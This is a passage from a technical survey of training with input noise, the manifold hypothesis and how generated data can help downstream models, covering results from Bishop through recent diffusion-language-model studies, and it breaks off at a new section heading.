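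Training with noise and training with the gradient penalty can smooth a function by different amounts. Suppose the true function is a sine wave, the inputs are evenly spread, and data are unlimited. Let k be 2π divided by the length of one cycle. Training with Gaussian noise multiplies the height of the wave by exp(−h²k²/2), while the gradient penalty multiplies it by 1/(1 + h²k²). For a cycle of length 1 and h = 0.05, noise lowers the wave by 5 per cent and the penalty lowers it by 9 per cent. As h shrinks, the reduction from the penalty approaches twice the reduction from noise. The two differ because the second-derivative term, though tiny at the minimum, still affects where the minimum lies. Bishop's formula therefore gives the right kind of smoothing, but the amount can be wrong.

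Scarce data cause a more serious problem, because each input in a small training set usually has a single label, with no others to average it with. The penalty also applies only at the training inputs, so a flexible enough function can pass through every label, stay flat at each training input and change steeply in between. Its training loss and penalty are both zero, even though it has fitted every random error in the labels.

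Real noise does not prevent this either if h is small compared with the gaps between examples. An unrestricted model then copies the label of the nearest example. To average out label errors, the noise must be wide enough for the clouds around neighbouring examples to overlap, but narrow compared with the distance over which the true function bends. In a small data set, there may be no noise level that satisfies both conditions, and any gain then depends on the model's own restrictions. The conflict is worse in high dimensions, where examples lie far apart and, as *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) points out, Gaussian noise mostly moves points off the surface on which the data lie.

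The argument also relies on the model being flexible enough for f to get close to m. Otherwise, f − m does not shrink with h, and the second-derivative term remains, except in linear models, whose second derivatives are zero. With larger noise, the neglected terms of order h⁴ also begin to matter, and they include a penalty on squared second derivatives.

### Blurring the target

Reed and colleagues describe the effect of noise as a change in the target function. As in kernel regression, the best prediction at a noisy input x′ is an average of the targets of the clean inputs it could have come from. If the training data cover the whole input space evenly, the average is

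∫ t(x′ − u) p(u) du,

where t is the clean target and p is the density of the noise. This operation is a convolution, which is also how image software blurs a photograph. It does not require the noise to be small.

In the toy problem, the probability of the label +1 jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at zero. Gaussian noise with h = 0.2 turns the jump into a ramp, which reaches 0.61 at x = 0.1 and 0.70 at x = 0.2. The ramp still crosses 0.5 at zero, so the best cut-off stays the same and the classifications are right even though the predicted probabilities near the boundary are wrong.

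Blurring does harm when the target has real detail narrower than the noise. Suppose +1 were the likelier label only between 0 and 0.2, with a probability of 0.8 inside this band and 0.2 elsewhere. With h = 0.1, the blurred probability at the centre of the band is 0.61, so the model still predicts +1 there. With h = 0.2 it is 0.43, and the model predicts −1 everywhere. The error rate inside the band, which contains a tenth of the inputs, then rises from 20 to 80 per cent, and the overall rate rises from 20 to 26 per cent. In a small sample, such a band can look just like one or two misleading labels, and blurring removes both.

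Reed and colleagues calculate the blur exactly for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, where each hidden unit responds along an S-shaped curve, the cumulative Gaussian. Averaging over Gaussian noise has the same effect as dividing the unit's input weights by √(1 + h²‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the overall size of those weights (w here is not the share of the loss). With h = 0.1, a size of 1 hardly changes, but a size of 50 falls to 9.8. The effective size always stays below 1/h, so noise limits how abruptly a hidden unit can switch on.

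### Smoothness in kernel regression and density estimation

If blurring removes detail, it should help most when the model is rougher than the function it has to learn. *Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind for kernel regression trained by gradient descent. The kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and its smoothness determines how smooth a function must be for the method to learn it easily. Averaging over input noise makes the kernel smoother by convolving it with the noise density.

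Let s be the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. In D dimensions, the best possible error shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+D)), where n is the number of training examples, so smoother functions are easier to learn. With D = 2 and s = 4, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 2.5. Ordinary kernel ridge regression reaches this rate if the kernel is at least half as smooth as the true function. Ding and colleagues show that with suitable noise an even rougher kernel can reach it, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the smoothness of the kernel and that of the true function both exceed D/2.

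The result may be relevant to neural networks, because very wide networks with the common ReLU activation function behave like regression with a rough kernel. As well as noise, the proofs require either early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the labels too closely, or weight decay, which penalises large weights. Weight decay reduces the number of training steps required from a power of n to a power of log n.

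Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, apply noise to a task where overfitting is especially severe. The model predicts a probability density for y at each x, rather than a single number, and training maximises the density at the observed values. A flexible model can raise that density without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the training points.

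Adding noise with standard deviation h to both x and y changes the expected value of any smooth loss by about h²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all the coordinates that receive noise. When the loss is minus the log density, the noise penalises sharp peaks in that density. This penalty comes from the second derivatives, which drop out in Bishop's derivation.

A one-point example shows how this prevents spikes. Suppose the model places a Gaussian of width s exactly on a training value y. Ignoring constants, the loss without noise is log s, which falls without limit as s shrinks. With noise of size h in y, the loss becomes log s + h²/(2s²), which is lowest at s = h, so the noise keeps the spike from becoming narrower than h.

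Rothfuss and colleagues also prove that, as n grows, the method converges to the best density in the model class if h shrinks to zero and n h^D grows without limit. Here D is the total number of coordinates in x and y. In their simulations, a fixed amount of noise helped with small samples but stopped the model from improving as the dataset grew.

They compared noise with weight decay, two other penalties on the weights and a Bayesian method, using three kinds of neural density model on five real data sets and tuning each method by cross-validation. Noise gave the best or equal best test score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and data set. On the Boston housing data, with about 400 training examples, it raised one model's average log density to −2.49, from −3.29 with weight decay. This is stronger evidence than the experiments of the early 1990s provided, because the comparison networks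 in those experiments had no protection against overfitting. But the evidence comes from density estimation, where penalties on the weights control the shape of the output only indirectly.

### Noisy copies or an explicit penalty?

The formulas above average over all possible noise. Training on a finite set of noisy copies only approximates that average, so the penalty has some random error.

In the linear example, noise with h² = 0.1 lowered the expected squared error of the slope from 0.4 to 0.364. But if the model is trained on only one noisy copy of each example, the random draw of noise adds a variance of roughly 0.06, which is more than the 0.036 gain. With ten copies per example, the extra variance falls to about 0.006 and most of the gain remains. Ridge regression gives the full gain without any noisy copies.

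Flexible models can also fit the added noise. In the networks that Dhifallah and Lu analysed, the test error without added noise peaks at about one trainable weight per example, when the network can just fit every label. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, the peak moves to about ℓ weights per example. For 100 examples, a network with 500 trainable weights is well past the peak without noise, but at the peak with five noisy copies of each example. In one of their simulations, 180 copies per example gave almost the same error as the theoretical limit, though the number needed depended on the size of the network.

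A fixed set of generated samples has the same weakness. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) bounds the generalisation gap for a simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Stronger noise makes the estimate depend less on each example, but it also increases the mismatch with the real distribution and adds more variability. The bound combines these effects, so it is lowest at an intermediate amount of noise.

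An explicit penalty is the better choice when it is easy to compute. For linear models, ridge regression gives the exact answer, so there is no reason to sample. Bishop recommends penalties for most neural networks as well, partly because optimisers that process the whole data set at once would otherwise need many noisy copies of it. On data from oil pipelines, training error changed with the strength of the penalty much as it did with the amount of noise when ten noisy copies of each point were used. Avoiding sampling can also save a lot of time. Reed and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a 1992 personal computer to average a small network's output over 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a grid, whereas their formula took a few seconds.

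That advantage is smaller for modern networks, which train on small batches and can draw fresh noise for each one with almost no extra computation. Noise also tests the model some distance from each example, while a gradient penalty controls it only in the immediate neighbourhood. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues make this point in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011), and propose combining the two methods by penalising the gradient at a noisy copy of the input instead of the input itself. This also penalises the second derivatives without computing them. They tested several methods on images of handwritten digits, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

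| Training method | MNIST | MNIST, black and white | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight penalty | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the gradient penalty give almost identical error rates, as expected from Bishop's theorem, and both clearly do better than the weight penalty. The extra gain from combining them is less certain, since on USPS it amounts to five of the 2,007 test images.

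### Recent tests with limited data

Adding noise to training data can improve a model's accuracy on data from new sources while barely changing it on data from the training sources. *Noise Injection: Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Limited Size Datasets* (2025) tested this on small sets of medical images, applying one of several kinds of noise to each image on every pass. On test images from the same sources as the training data, accuracy was 0.772 with noise and 0.773 without. On images from other sources, it was 0.792 with noise and 0.714 without.

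The largest recent experiments use text. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. When text is scarce, developers train on the same text many times, and the model begins to memorise it. Tokens can't be shifted by a small amount, so noise here means hiding some tokens or replacing them with random ones. Bishop's expansion does not apply, but the aim is still to prevent the model from relying on the exact details of each example.

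A masked diffusion language model has this kind of noise built into its training. For each passage, the training program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens at random, and trains the model to restore them from the rest. The hidden tokens therefore differ on each pass over the text.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. (The loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct token, so lower is better.) At the model size recommended for a single pass, the diffusion model was far worse,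 at 10.65 against 7.07, so its advantage depends on using a lot of computation on little text.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Their one-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the noise. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masking tokens did not improve autoregressive models, but training them on up to 16 different token orderings nearly closed the gap. Ni and colleagues found that noise in the inputs helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap.

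Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.83% |
| Autoregressive, with randomly masked inputs | 47.98% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08% |
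| Autoregressive, weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Autoregressive, with 10% dropout | 51.30% |

Masking the inputs gave the autoregressive model almost all the benefit of diffusion. But two ordinary regularisers did better: stronger weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units in the network during training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared kinds and amounts of noise. They trained an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, usually for 100 passes. Without noise, the validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.912, 3.841 and 3.865 respectively, so a moderate amount worked best. Masking 15 per cent of the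 input tokens lowered the minimum to 3.910.

The best result, 3.805 after 68 passes, came from combining 5 per cent random replacement with reading half the passages backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead. With 15 per cent replacement, the minimum was 3.879, which is worse than the 3.841 reached using the other two changes without noise.

These gains may be partly due to a weak baseline, because Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the baseline matters by training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the autoregressive model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. With much stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.42 and 3.48 respectively. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage had disappeared,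 although the two models' losses are not strictly comparable because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the true one.

Noise still helped when added to strong weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each passage together with a randomly masked copy of it, which is close to adding generated samples to the real ones. The loss fell in all five repetitions at each of the five model sizes. It fell by about 0.006 for the smallest model (72 million parameters) and by 0.03, from 3.347 to 3.317, for the largest (1.4 billion). For data sets of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The comparison held the amount of text fixed but not the amount of computation, which was higher with the masked copies.

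## Why does it matter that data lie near a low-dimensional surface?

Photographs have thousands of coordinates but seem to vary in only a few dozen ways. Adding equal noise to every coordinate therefore moves a photograph almost entirely in directions in which real photographs never differ. A generator can do better if it places new samples along the surface where the real data lie. Its samples may be useful even if it puts too many in one part of that surface and too few in another.

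### Manifolds, tangent directions and intrinsic dimension

Suppose a camera takes colour photographs of a cup on a turntable, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates. As the turntable goes round, this point moves along a curve and returns to its start after a full turn. The angle of the cup is enough to locate any photograph on the curve. If the brightness of the lighting also varies, the photographs spread out over a two-dimensional surface.

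The curve and the surface are both manifolds. A manifold of dimension d is a set that, near any of its points, looks like a smoothly bent piece of flat d-dimensional space. The number d is the intrinsic dimension, and the number of recorded coordinates, D, is the ambient dimension. Each photograph has d tangent directions, in which one can start to move without leaving the surface, such as a slight turn of the cup or a slightly brighter lamp. The other D − d directions lead off the surface. Changing one pixel at random almost always leads off it too, because no combination of angle and brightness would produce the new picture.

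Theorems about manifolds usually assume a limit on how sharply the surface bends. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis, 2024) does this using the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The reach is small if the surface bends sharply, or if two parts that are far apart along the surface come close to each other.

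The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real high-dimensional data lie on or near such a surface, with d much smaller than D.

### How good is the evidence?

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated d for several standard image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of examples within a distance r of a point grows as r^d. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve, but multiplies it by about a thousand in ten dimensions, so in high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

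d̂ = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / T_j),

where the sum runs over the k − 1 nearest neighbours. For an image with its three nearest neighbours at distances 10, 10.5 and 11, the estimate is 14. The table gives the range that Pope and colleagues found as they varied k from 3 to 20.

| Collection | Recorded numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
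| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

These figures may well be too low. Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of dogs from a GAN, where the number of random inputs sets an upper limit on d. With ten random inputs, the estimates settled near 10. With 128, they never rose above about 32, so a real dimension of 100 could easily look like 30. Different methods also disagree: for CIFAR-10, the formula above gives 21 with k = 5, and three other estimators give 96, 11 and 7. All of these are small next to 3,072, but the true dimension is not well known.

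Intrinsic dimension seems to affect how many examples a network needs. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in GAN-generated images, and found that the networks needed more training images as the number of random inputs to the GAN rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, which raises D but not d, made almost no difference. They also added random noise once to every image in CIFAR-10. With noise in 2,560 dimensions, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 136 and 197, and the networks again needed more examples. This shows that noise in every direction destroys the low-dimensional structure, but it did not test augmentation, because the noisy images replaced the clean ones.

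A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which is implausible for a collection that contains images of both 1s and 8s. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class. Their test uses a limitation of generators such as VAEs and GANs, which turn random inputs into images through a continuous function. Such a function maps a connected set of inputs to a connected set of images, so a single generator that covers two separate surfaces must also produce some images in between. If the classes really are separate, using one generator per class should work better than using a single generator with the same total amount of computation.

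On CIFAR-10, training a separate generator for each class improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 146.7 to 133.3, whereas splitting the images at random worsened it to 154.7. The pattern was the same on MNIST and a collection of clothing pictures, but not on SVHN or CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a random split did better than a split by class. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse, possibly because each of the hundred generators had too few images to learn from. The estimated dimension also differed between classes in every collection except SVHN.

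A recent challenge to the manifold hypothesis comes from language models, which represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many other tokens lie within each distance of a given token. On a smooth manifold, plotting the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of the distance should give a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. They rejected the hypothesis wherever the slope changed by more than chance would explain.

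The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and at between 33 and 54 tokens in three other models. That is about one token in a thousand, but the test cannot confirm that the remaining tokens lie on a manifold. The estimated dimension was 20 or less for a quarter of GPT-2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter, which rules out a single manifold.

It is unclear how far this applies to images, because a vocabulary is a fixed list whose positions are learned in training, whereas photographs are samples from an outside source. A generator can work with an imperfect manifold as long as most examples have only a few directions of variation around them, and the evidence supports this weaker condition for images.

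### The cost of adding equal noise in every direction

Suppose that D is 3,072, d is 30, and each coordinate receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared length of the noise averages 0.1² × 3,072, so the noise moves the image by about 5.5. The part along the surface has a length of about 0.1 × √30, or 0.55. The part pointing off the surface therefore accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length. Moving an image by 5.5 along the surface would require a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, which would obscure a picture with pixel values between 0 and 1.

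In a simple two-dimensional example, one class lies on the line y = 0 and the other on the line y = 0.2, with examples 0.5 apart along each line. The noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the clouds of noisy copies around neighbouring examples to overlap. If the noise is equal in both directions, 34 per cent of the copies land closer to the other line than to their own, and so have the wrong label. Noise added only along the lines never moves a copy towards the other class, however large the noise is. Choosing the direction of the noise can therefore make it usable on a small data set where no level of equal noise would work.

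Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000), in *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training*, identified another drawback of adding noise, which comes from using a finite number of noisy copies. They analysed a simple classifier that counts how many noisy copies from each class fall in a small box around the input. This classifier is equivalent to one built from KDEs if the number of copies is unlimited, but with only R copies of each example, the counts depend partly on chance, which adds variance.

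For a copy to land in the box, every one of its coordinates must do so. If the data vary in only d directions, the new input lies on the surface, so all D − d components of the noise that lead off the surface must happen to be small. Let q be the probability that one of them is small enough. Only a fraction q^(D − d) of the copies that would otherwise count then reach the box, and R copies do the work of

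R q^(D − d).

Skurichina and colleagues call this the effective number of noise injections. Suppose the box extends one standard deviation of the noise to each side, so that q is 0.68. If d = 2, the effective number for 100 copies is about ten when D = 8 and about two when D = 12. Making more copies compensates for the loss, as does reducing the noise in directions that lead off the surface, which brings q close to 1.

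The formula should not be applied literally to photographs, where it would imply that no copies are useful. Neural networks do not count points in boxes, and Rifai and colleagues found that adding equal noise to all 784 coordinates reduced errors on handwritten digits. Noise that leads off the surface makes training less efficient, but it has no effect on an unrestricted model if the surface is flat and the number of copies is unlimited. Such noise is equally likely whichever training example it came from, so it cancels out of the kernel-regression weights.

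### Directing the noise towards neighbours

Nobody knows the true surface, but an example's neighbours give an idea of which way it runs. Skurichina and colleagues therefore found the k nearest neighbours of each example within its own class and added random multiples of the differences between them:

x′ = xᵢ + c Σ εⱼ (xᵢⱼ − xᵢ).

Here xᵢⱼ is the j-th neighbour of xᵢ, each εⱼ is an independent Gaussian number, and c sets the overall size. The new point can lie on either side of xᵢ but always stays in the flat space through xᵢ and its neighbours.

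They compared this directed noise with equal noise on four artificial problems, each with two classes:

- In the first, two of the eight features trace concentric arcs, with radii of 6.2 for one class and 10 for the other. The remaining six features are independent noise, so the data vary in all eight directions.
- The second has the same arcs, but the other six features follow from the first two, which gives it an intrinsic dimension of two.
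- The third has three features. The first two have the same distribution in both classes, and the third follows a sine-like function of the first that differs between the classes.
- The fourth has 12 features, ten of which follow from the other two.

The model trained on the noisy data was a network with three hidden units. On each pass, noisy versions replaced the whole training set, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs, or 100 for the third problem. When the training set was small, directed noise gave lower errors than equal noise on the problems with low intrinsic dimension. It had no advantage on the first problem, where the data vary in every direction. Using between two and five neighbours made little difference, but the researchers tuned the size of the noise separately for each number, which may have hidden an effect.

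They also varied the number of noisy copies on the second and fourth problems, with 50 and 20 training examples per class. The error fell as the number of copies grew, then levelled off. Directed noise worked better with few copies, and the two kinds of noise did about equally well with very many. The analysis of the box-counting classifier predicts this pattern, which suggests that the same mechanism operates in a small network. However, the researchers built these problems to have low intrinsic dimension, so the results are weak evidence of how often real data would benefit.

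### Manifold Parzen Windows

Directed noise also corresponds to a kind of KDE. Vincent and Bengio (2002), in *Manifold Parzen Windows*, replaced the round bumps of the ordinary KDE, also known as the Parzen windows estimator, with flattened ones that they compare to pancakes. The method builds the bump at each training point xᵢ in three steps:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ and subtract xᵢ from each.
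2. Find the directions v₁, v₂, … in which these differences are largest, and keep the first few, together with the average squared size λ₁, λ₂, … of the differences along each.
3. Place a Gaussian at xᵢ with these variances along the chosen directions, and add a small variance σ² in every direction.

If xᵢ is at the origin and has neighbours at (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the bump has a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, before adding σ². This small extra variance is needed because a Gaussian with no width in some directions has no proper density.

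To draw a sample, one picks a training point at random and computes

x′ = xᵢ + Σ √λₘ εₘ vₘ + σε,

where the εₘ are independent Gaussian numbers and ε is Gaussian noise in all D coordinates. Keeping no directions gives the ordinary KDE with bandwidth σ, and hence equal noise. Keeping every direction that the neighbours span and setting σ to zero gives the directed noise of Skurichina and colleagues, with c equal to 1/√k. Equal and directed noise therefore differ only in the shape of the kernel.

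Vincent and Bengio tested the density estimates in three experiments. The first used 300 points scattered narrowly around a curve in the plane, and the second used 5,400 images of the digit 2. In the third, they estimated one density for each class of USPS digits and used these densities to classify the digits.

| Test | Ordinary KDE | Manifold Parzen Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Curve, average log density (higher is better) | 1.18 | 1.47 |
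| Digit 2, average log density (higher is better) | 197 | 695 |
| USPS digits, error rate | 5.08% | 4.08% |

On the curve, the best bandwidth for the ordinary KDE was much larger than the true scatter of 0.01, because round bumps must be wide to fill the gaps between points. The new method found a width close to the true scatter. On the USPS digits, its error was also slightly lower than the support vector machine's 4.68 per cent, though the difference was 12 of the 2,007 test images.

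An unrestricted classifier trained on unlimited samples from Vincent and Bengio's estimated class densities would learn the same rule as the classifier in the last row. Better-shaped noise would therefore reduce its error from 5.08 to 4.08 per cent. Vincent and Bengio did not test this by training another model on samples from their estimate.

The method works poorly when data are sparse, because to identify 30 tangent directions it needs at least 30 neighbours, all close enough for the surface between them to be nearly flat. *Non-Local Manifold Parzen Windows* (Bengio, Larochelle and Vincent, 2005) addresses this with a version that does not rely only on each point's neighbours, so it can generalise the tangent directions to places with little training data. A deep generator takes this generalisation further. If its training data show one cup from many angles, what it learns about turning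 cups may help it to vary another cup that appears only once.

### Interpolating between neighbours

SMOTE, a widely used method for enlarging rare classes, is close to directed noise. It picks an example from the rare class and one of that example's nearest neighbours in the class, then places a new example at a random position on the straight line between them. *Generalization Effects of K-Neighbor Interpolation Training*, which predates SMOTE, describes a method that trains a network on the lines connecting each training point to its k nearest neighbours, to make the network accurate between the training points as well as at them.

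Interpolation only produces points between existing examples, whereas directed noise can go beyond them. Both methods move in straight lines, so they leave the surface where it curves. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two examples lies 0.03 inside the circle if they are 30 degrees apart, and 0.29 inside if they are 90 degrees apart. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between neighbours, so these methods work well on dense data but poorly when data are sparse.

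### Error rates that depend on d

A KDE also needs less data when the intrinsic dimension is low. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of training points within a bandwidth h of a given place is proportional to n h^d instead of n h^D, which is far larger when h is small, so the estimate varies less. If density is measured per unit of area on the surface instead of per unit of volume in the whole space, the best mean squared error shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)) under the usual smoothness conditions. With d = 30, halving this error takes about 360 times as much data, whereas the formula for the full 3,072 dimensions gave a factor of 2⁷⁶⁹. Skurichina and colleagues similarly concluded that the number of examples a KDE classifier needs to hold the variance constant grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, not the number of features.

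A KDE with round bumps can thus estimate the density along the surface reasonably well, yet its samples still scatter off the surface. Diffusion models do not have this drawback, and Azangulov and colleagues proved that they too can learn at a rate set by d. If the density on the surface has about α derivatives, the error of the learned distribution, measured by how far one would have to move its samples to match the real one, shrinks as

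n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)),

up to logarithmic factors. The ambient dimension D enters only through a logarithm.

This is still slow if the density is rough. With d = 30 and α = 1, halving the error takes 65,536 times as much data. Locating the surface can be much easier. The best possible rate is n^(−β/d), where β is the number of derivatives the surface has. With β = 8, halving this error takes about 13 times as much data. The two errors measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but a generator can evidently fit a smooth surface well while its density on that surface is still badly wrong.

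### The right surface with the wrong density

Diffusion models have a further reason to learn the surface first. During training, the network learns the score, which is the direction in which the log density of the noisy data rises fastest. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expanded the score for a small noise level σ. Near the surface it is

score(x) ≈ −(x − P(x))/σ² + (terms that do not grow as σ shrinks),

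where P(x) is the nearest point on the surface. The first term pulls the sample straight back to the surface. Everything about how the data are distributed along the surface sits in the second group of terms.

With σ = 0.01, the first term, which pulls points towards the surface, has size 200 at a distance of 0.02 from it. If the log density has a slope of 1 along the surface, a network error of size 5 is a fortieth of that pull but five times the slope. Such a network would produce samples very close to the surface but in the wrong proportions.

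Li and colleagues proved this in the limit as σ goes to zero. The samples concentrate on the surface as long as the error in the score grows more slowly than 1/σ². Recovering the true density requires the error to shrink to zero, because an error of constant size is compatible with any smooth density on the surface. They also trained a network to estimate the score for data on an ellipse and used it to draw samples at σ = 0.01. Even in this simple case, the distribution of the samples differed substantially from the true one.

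The theorem assumes a known error in the distribution of the final samples and does not track how errors build up during sampling. It also does not establish how many examples the network needs. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) give a result for finite data in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They compare the output of a diffusion model with a two-step procedure that adds Gaussian noise to real examples and then moves each noisy point to the nearest point on the surface. When the procedure is applied to the training set, the first step draws samples from a KDE and the second removes the part of the noise that leads off the surface. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, it would discard nearly all of the 5.5 units of noise and keep the 0.55 along the surface.

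The guarantee is that every small region of the surface receives at least a fixed fraction of its true share of samples. The training examples leave gaps of size proportional to n^(−1/d). The diffusion model meets this guarantee for regions down to a size of about n^(−β/(4d)), which is smaller when β is greater than 4. With 10,000 examples, β = 8 and d = 10, these sizes are 0.40 and 0.16, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 30 they are 0.74 and 0.54, so the advantage shrinks as the intrinsic dimension grows.

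The proof requires the learned score, at low noise levels, to have exactly the form that comes from the distance to some smooth surface. It also requires the intrinsic dimension to be known and the surface to be a single connected piece, although Brown and colleagues found otherwise for images. So the theorem shows that a generator with the right built-in assumptions can learn the surface quickly. For ordinary networks, the evidence is experimental. Shen and colleagues found that the learned score lined up with the direction to the surface early in training, well before the model began to memorise its training examples.

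Suppose a generator's samples lie on roughly the right surface and carry the right labels. A sample close to a real photograph of a cup may show the cup slightly turned or under a different lamp, still with the label "cup". Training on both teaches the downstream model that these changes do not affect the answer. Like added noise, the generated samples penalise steep gradients, but only along the surface, so the model's output can still change quickly in the directions that separate one class from another. Noise added equally in all directions penalises steepness in those directions too.

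The wrong density matters less for this purpose. If the generator makes too many brightly lit cups, the downstream model trains on more of them than necessary, but it learns nothing false about them. The theorem of Xu and colleagues also suggests this, since it shows that a wrong distribution of inputs can still lead to the best rule. The argument would fail if parts of the surface received almost no samples, and the theorem of Li and colleagues does not rule that out.

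### Where the argument breaks down

The first requirement is that the label stay constant along the surface. This is reasonable for cups and digits but usually false in regression, where the target varies along the surface. If the task is to predict the angle of the cup, a turned cup with the old label is a wrong example, so the generator has to learn how the label changes as well as where the inputs lie. Medical images may fall between these cases if a benign lesion can change gradually into a malignant one. The toy problem with inputs between −1 and 1 fails for a different reason. Its inputs fill the whole interval, so D and d are both 1 and there is no lower-dimensional surface to find.

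The surfaces of different classes must also stay apart by more than the generator's error. Brown and colleagues found indirect evidence that they mostly do, but accept that some classes may touch, such as ones and sevens in MNIST. Where two surfaces nearly meet, a small error can move a sample onto the wrong surface without changing its label. A generator that uses a single continuous function for all classes also produces images between classes. Giving the generator the class as an input prevents this, though it can still produce images between separate groups within a class.

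The generator must also learn the surface from the same training set as the downstream model, and it may fail if that set is very small. In the experiment with 50 handwritten digits, generated samples helped a classifier less than noisy copies of the training digits did, which suggests that the generator had not found the surface. Fifty examples are very few for data with an intrinsic dimension of around ten.

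No study described here tests the whole argument directly. That would require training a classifier on samples from a generator with an accurate surface and a deliberately wrong density. Li and colleagues did the generator part of this experiment but did not train a classifier. They changed one line of a standard sampling procedure so that, in theory, it spreads samples evenly over the surface whatever the true density is. When they applied this change to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, the images were slightly more varied in nearly every comparison, and they matched their prompts at least as well.

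## How can a generator offer more than the data it was trained on?

A generator fitted only to the training set cannot add information about the true distribution. Its samples can still help train a downstream model, because they reflect assumptions in the generator's design, such as smoothness, that the downstream model lacks. Whether they help depends on how accurate those assumptions are and on which assumptions are already built into the downstream model.

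### The data processing inequality

The objection to generated data rests on a standard theorem of information theory. Let θ stand for the unknown true distribution, X for the training set and G for the generated samples. The mutual information I(θ; X) measures how much, on average, seeing X reduces one's uncertainty about θ. Once X is fixed, G depends only on the program and its random numbers, which have no connection with θ. The data processing inequality then states that

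I(θ; G) ≤ I(θ; X).

Keeping the real examples alongside the generated ones does not get round this. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(θ; X, G) = I(θ; X) + I(θ; G | X) = I(θ; X),

because G reveals nothing more about θ to someone who already has X. The generated samples therefore add exactly nothing, however good the generator. The argument does not apply to open-set augmentation, where the generator has also seen outside data.

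Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips. The obvious generator is a simulated coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, and 90 simulated flips give about 63 more heads. These flips add no information about the real coin. The estimate stays near 0.7, but a statistician who mistook all 100 flips for real ones would calculate its standard error as 0.046 instead of the correct 0.145.

### What the inequality leaves open

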